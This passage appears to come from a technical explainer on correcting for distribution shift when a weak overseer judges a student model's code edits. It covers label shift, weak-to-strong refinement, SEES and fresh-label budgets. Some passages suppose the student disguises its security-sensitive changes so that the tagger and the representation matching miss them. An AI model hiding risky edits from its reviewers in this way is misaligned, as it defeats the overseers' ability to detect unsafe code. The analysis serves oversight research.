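**A** = [1, 0.24; 0.30, 0.128] and **B** = [0.82, 0.152; 0.214, 0.0704].

The eigenvalues of **A**⁻¹**B**, the factors by which this matrix stretches its special directions, are 0.9 and 0.5, the shares of acceptable edits in the two hidden types. The matching eigenvectors give the proxy rates, 10% and 80%. The developer can't tell from the calculation which type to call "security-sensitive", but the predictions don't depend on the names. The developer can then estimate the new mix as in label shift. If 45% of the queries mention a password, half of all queries belong to the second type, and reweighting the types gives such an edit a 59% chance of being acceptable, as in the first table.

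The calculation fails if the two types have the same share of acceptable edits for a given note, because the eigenvalues are then equal. The input and the proxy must also each have at least as many possible values as there are types.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data with two hidden groups, one of which made up 10% of the source and 90% of the target. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

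| Method | Score on the target |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 |
| Covariate-shift weights | 0.33 |
| Label-shift weights, using the true class ratio | 0.68 |
| BBSE | 0.68 |
| Neural network built around the concept and the proxy | 0.81 |
| Similar network without that structure | 0.67 |
| Reweighting by group, with the groups known in the source | 0.92 |
| Training on target labels | 0.92 |

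The comparison is a little unfair to label-shift methods because, with two classes, a label-shift correction multiplies every case's odds by the same number and so can't change the ranking. Still, the ranking needed fixing here, and the structured network recovered about half of the loss. The eigenvalue method was more fragile on continuous data, and with a noisy proxy it did worse than no correction.

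The simulated data satisfied the assumptions by design, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that real data usually offer no way to test them, since nobody observes the hidden group. In code review, the assumption about the reviewer's note is the weakest, because a flaw often depends on a detail that a short note leaves out. The verdict then depends directly on the edit as well as through the note.

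### Weak labels as a change in hidden proportions

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) describe weak-to-strong training itself as a change in hidden proportions. In their framework, a pretrained model can answer a question in several ways, called concepts, and uses each some of the time. The aligned model the developer wants would use the same concepts in different proportions. The weak model already has the right proportions, but its answers within each concept are flawed.

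In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, for example, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had weak models teach a stronger one to talk like a pirate. When they asked the small model Falcon 7B who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in the right style, a pirate's voice, but got the content wrong, naming John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

The framework assumes that the questions come from the same distribution throughout, but the model's way of answering them changes. A change in the mix of situations would therefore be an additional problem.

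Training on the weak labels can't produce the aligned model. For numerical answers, suppose the student gives weight η to its own original answers and 1 − η to the weak labels. With unlimited data, its bias approaches

η × (bias of its original answers) + (1 − η) × (bias of the weak labels).

The original answers cover situations in the wrong proportions and the weak labels are flawed, so no choice of η removes the error unless the two biases happen to cancel.

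*Label refinement* avoids copying the weak model's mistakes. The developer shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples, has it answer the training questions afresh, and trains it on the new answers. The content now comes from the strong model, but the model has to infer the intended concept from the examples. The share of refined answers that use concept *k* is

Σ over *k*′ of (true share of *k*′) × (chance of inferring *k* from examples of *k*′).

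This is the mixing identity again, with the strong model replacing the tagger. Refinement uses the resulting shares without correcting them, just as a developer might count tags without inverting the confusion matrix and report 45% type B instead of 50%.

With a fixed number of examples in the prompt, the strong model usually leaves some probability on the wrong concepts, and answering more training questions doesn't remove it. The 2024 paper proves that the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, but its proof covers a target with only one concept.

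Somerstep and colleagues therefore propose to estimate the proportions and the content separately:

1. Fit a mixture to the strong model's original answers, and to the weak model's answers from before its alignment. This gives the strong model's components, meaning how it answers under each concept.
2. Fit a mixture to the weak labels. This gives the target proportions, along with the weak model's flawed components.
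3. Pair each component of the weak labels with the most similar component from the first step.
4. Combine the strong model's components with the proportions from the weak labels.

If the weak model's earlier answers aren't available, the developer can compare the weak labels with the strong model's components directly.

The procedure requires the components to be linearly independent, so that different proportions can't produce the same answers. The pairing also requires each flawed component to be closer to its own counterpart than to any other. If a weak model imitated a pirate so badly that it sounded more like the default assistant, the pairing would be wrong. If these conditions hold and the fitting step converges, the estimate converges to the aligned model as both datasets grow. For one common model of language, the proof also requires every hidden state to have a word that occurs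 in no other state.

The persona experiment used four small models, including Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, to teach GPT-4o-mini. The researchers grouped GPT-4o-mini's own answers into clusters, picked the cluster most similar to the weak labels and trained it on that cluster. Training on the weak labels taught it the persona but made its answers less accurate. Refinement kept the accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. The two-step procedure transferred the persona and kept the accuracy.

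The 2024 paper reports results for several other methods on the same task. GPT-4o graded content and style from 1 to 10 on two sets of 100 questions, and the table averages the grades over the four weak models.

| Method | TruthfulQA: content | TruthfulQA: style | AlpacaEval: content | AlpacaEval: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Weak model trains GPT-3.5, which trains GPT-4o-mini | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
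| Training on weak labels and the strong model's own answers together | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The last row matches the bias formula. Adding the model's own answers protects the content but pulls the style back toward the original.

A persona is an easy test for the two-step procedure. Somerstep and colleagues assumed that the original model was a mixture of a desired and an undesired persona, and a pirate's answers are easy to tell from an ordinary assistant's. They call the procedure idealized and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The procedure also takes all its content from the strong model. If that model can't already identify which security-sensitive changes are safe, correcting the proportions of the mixture won't add that ability.

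### When the label and a few features change

Label shift requires everything within a type to stay the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, relax this to *sparse joint shift*. The label and a few features may change together in any way, as long as the other features keep the same distribution for each combination of the two:

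*q*(other features | shifted features, label) = *p*(other features | shifted features, label).

With no shifted features, this is ordinary label shift.

Suppose the tagger labels 5% of routine (type A) edits in Python as "B" and 30% of those in C, and catches 80% of type B in both languages. In the calibration set, 80% of routine edits are in Python, so the tagger labels 10% of type A as "B" overall, as before. The team then moves most of its work to C, so that 80% of the edits among the queries are in C. Type B still makes up 20% of the edits in each language, but the tag rate rises to 36%, and the usual inversion estimates type B's share at (0.36 − 0.10)/0.70, or 37%, instead of 20%.

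Inverting separately by language gives the right answer. The tag rate is 20% in Python and 40% in C, so the estimates are

(0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 20% and (0.40 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 20%.

Tasche (2023) derives this conditional version of the confusion-matrix method in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*. Its importance weights differ by language as well as by type. The method works only if the tags contain information about the type beyond what the language provides. If the tagger used only the language, every edit in C would get the same tag and the confusion matrix for C could not be inverted.

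Here the developer knew that the language had shifted. Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, also searches for the features that shifted, by finding weights that depend on only a few features and make the calibration cases resemble the queries. The number of shifted features has to be small. If more than half could shift, two rival explanations could together involve every feature, leaving no stable feature to decide between them.

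In one experiment, a model predicted COVID-19 test results. In the source data, 40% of results were positive in both age groups. In the target data, the rate was 80% among older people and 50% among younger ones. The model's accuracy fell by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a fall of 16.7 points, BBSE 26.3 and a covariate-shift method 1.6. On natural differences between US states and between years, the better of two versions of SEES had typical errors of 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for BBSE. When only the label shifted, SEES was slightly less accurate than BBSE.

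A good match between the reweighted cases and the queries doesn't show that SEES has found the right features. Tasche points out that assuming covariate shift always gives a perfect match, even when that assumption is wrong, because its weights can reproduce any distribution of inputs. The team therefore has to choose which features may shift based partly on knowledge of the situation, such as its move to C.

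SEES also did less well in later tests. Amoukou and colleagues simulated joint shifts on three tabular datasets and compared SEES with their own feature-matching method. In the group where the model's error rose most, by 27 to 34 points, the two versions of SEES misjudged the new error by 22 and 24 points on average, while the feature-matching method was off by 6.

### Stability in a learned representation

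In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues allow the raw inputs to change completely. They assume *generalized label shift*, meaning that some representation of the input keeps the same distribution within each class. For example, handwritten digits from two sources can look different as images but have similar outlines.

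The developer has to learn such a representation without labels for the queries. A common approach trains a network until its features have the same overall distribution in both datasets, but this goes wrong when the mix has changed. If type B makes up 20% of the calibration set and 50% of the queries, a classifier using these features would label the same share of cases "B" in both. Its error rates on the two datasets would then add up to at least 30 percentage points, whatever that share is.

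Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore reweight the calibration cases before matching. During training, they repeatedly estimate the importance weights from the current classifier's confusion matrix and adjust the features so that the reweighted calibration cases match the queries. In a test from synthetic to real images, this raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.5%. When they removed 70% of the source images from half of the classes, which made the mixes differ more, the gain was from 52.9% to 60.2%. These figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in training, and a developer without target labels couldn't tell when to stop.

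A representation can also satisfy the assumption and be useless, as it would if it gave every edit the same value. Matching the overall features guarantees stability within each class if the classes occupy separate regions in both datasets, but the developer can check that separation only in the calibration set. If the student disguises its security-sensitive changes, the network could place them among the routine edits, estimate that the mix has not changed, and still match the features perfectly.

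### A small budget of fresh labels

New labels can reveal what no reweighting of old ones can, such as the ban on the encryption library. Suppose a security engineer works out the right verdict on 100 type B queries and finds that the overseer was right on 50. The standard error is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 5 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. It excludes the old accuracy of 70%. That figure is itself an estimate from 200 calibration cases, but even so, the fall is 3.4 standard errors. A smaller fall is much harder to detect with this budget. If the true accuracy were 60%, a test at the 5% level would miss the change about 60% of the time.

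The developer doesn't know in advance which queries are type B, so finding about 100 of them in the half-and-half mix would take 200 randomly sampled labels. Sampling by tag takes 160. About 89 of 100 queries tagged "B" are type B, as are about 11 of 60 tagged "A". The 11 represent the fifth of type B queries that the tagger misses, so each should count about twice as much as one of the 89. If the overseer is equally accurate on both groups, the standard error is 5.2 points.

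Labels on edits tagged "A" are worth the engineer's time because they can expose disguised changes. In the example from the previous section, the tag rate stayed at 24% although half of the queries were type B. From the calibration set, the developer would expect 3 security-sensitive changes among 60 edits tagged "A", but the engineer would find about 24. Labels on edits tagged "B" would expose the new framework, because far fewer of those edits than expected would be security-sensitive. In both cases, the labels also provide new error rates for the tagger.

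To estimate the share of the student's work that is acceptable, a developer can combine the labels with the overseer's verdicts on all the other queries. With a weak overseer, the verdicts add little. Suppose half of the work is acceptable and the overseer, as after the ban, is right 72.5% of the time, with errors equally common on good and bad edits. A random sample of 200 labels alone gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the same labels to correct the verdicts, gives 3.7 points even with unlimited verdicts. PPI++, which gives the verdicts less weight, gives 3.2 points, about the same as 250 labels alone. If the overseer were right 82.5% of the time, PPI++ with the same 200 labels would be about as precise as 350 labels alone.

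These averages hide a large difference between the types. If the overseer is right on half of type B, and errs equally often on good and bad edits, its verdicts there are no better than coin tosses, while its verdicts on the routine edits of type A are still very informative. The developer should therefore rely on the verdicts for type A and use most of the labels on type B.

Fresh labels also help with training. In Amoukou and colleagues' simulated joint shifts, further training on labelled target data improved the models by 37% to 50%, depending on the size of the shift. The best reweighting of source data improved them by 6% to 18%, and most of that came from the additional source data, since training on the same data without weights gave 4% to 17%. The training on target data used a whole calibration set of labels, so a budget of 100 labels would probably achieve less.

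All of this depends on the engineer's verdicts being right. If the engineer is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the overseer's, an overseer with a true accuracy of 70% will appear to have 66%, and one with 50% will still appear to have 50%, so the fall looks smaller but remains visible. If the engineer hasn't heard about the ban either, the two will agree on the 100 edits per thousand that use the old library, and the new labels will show no fall.
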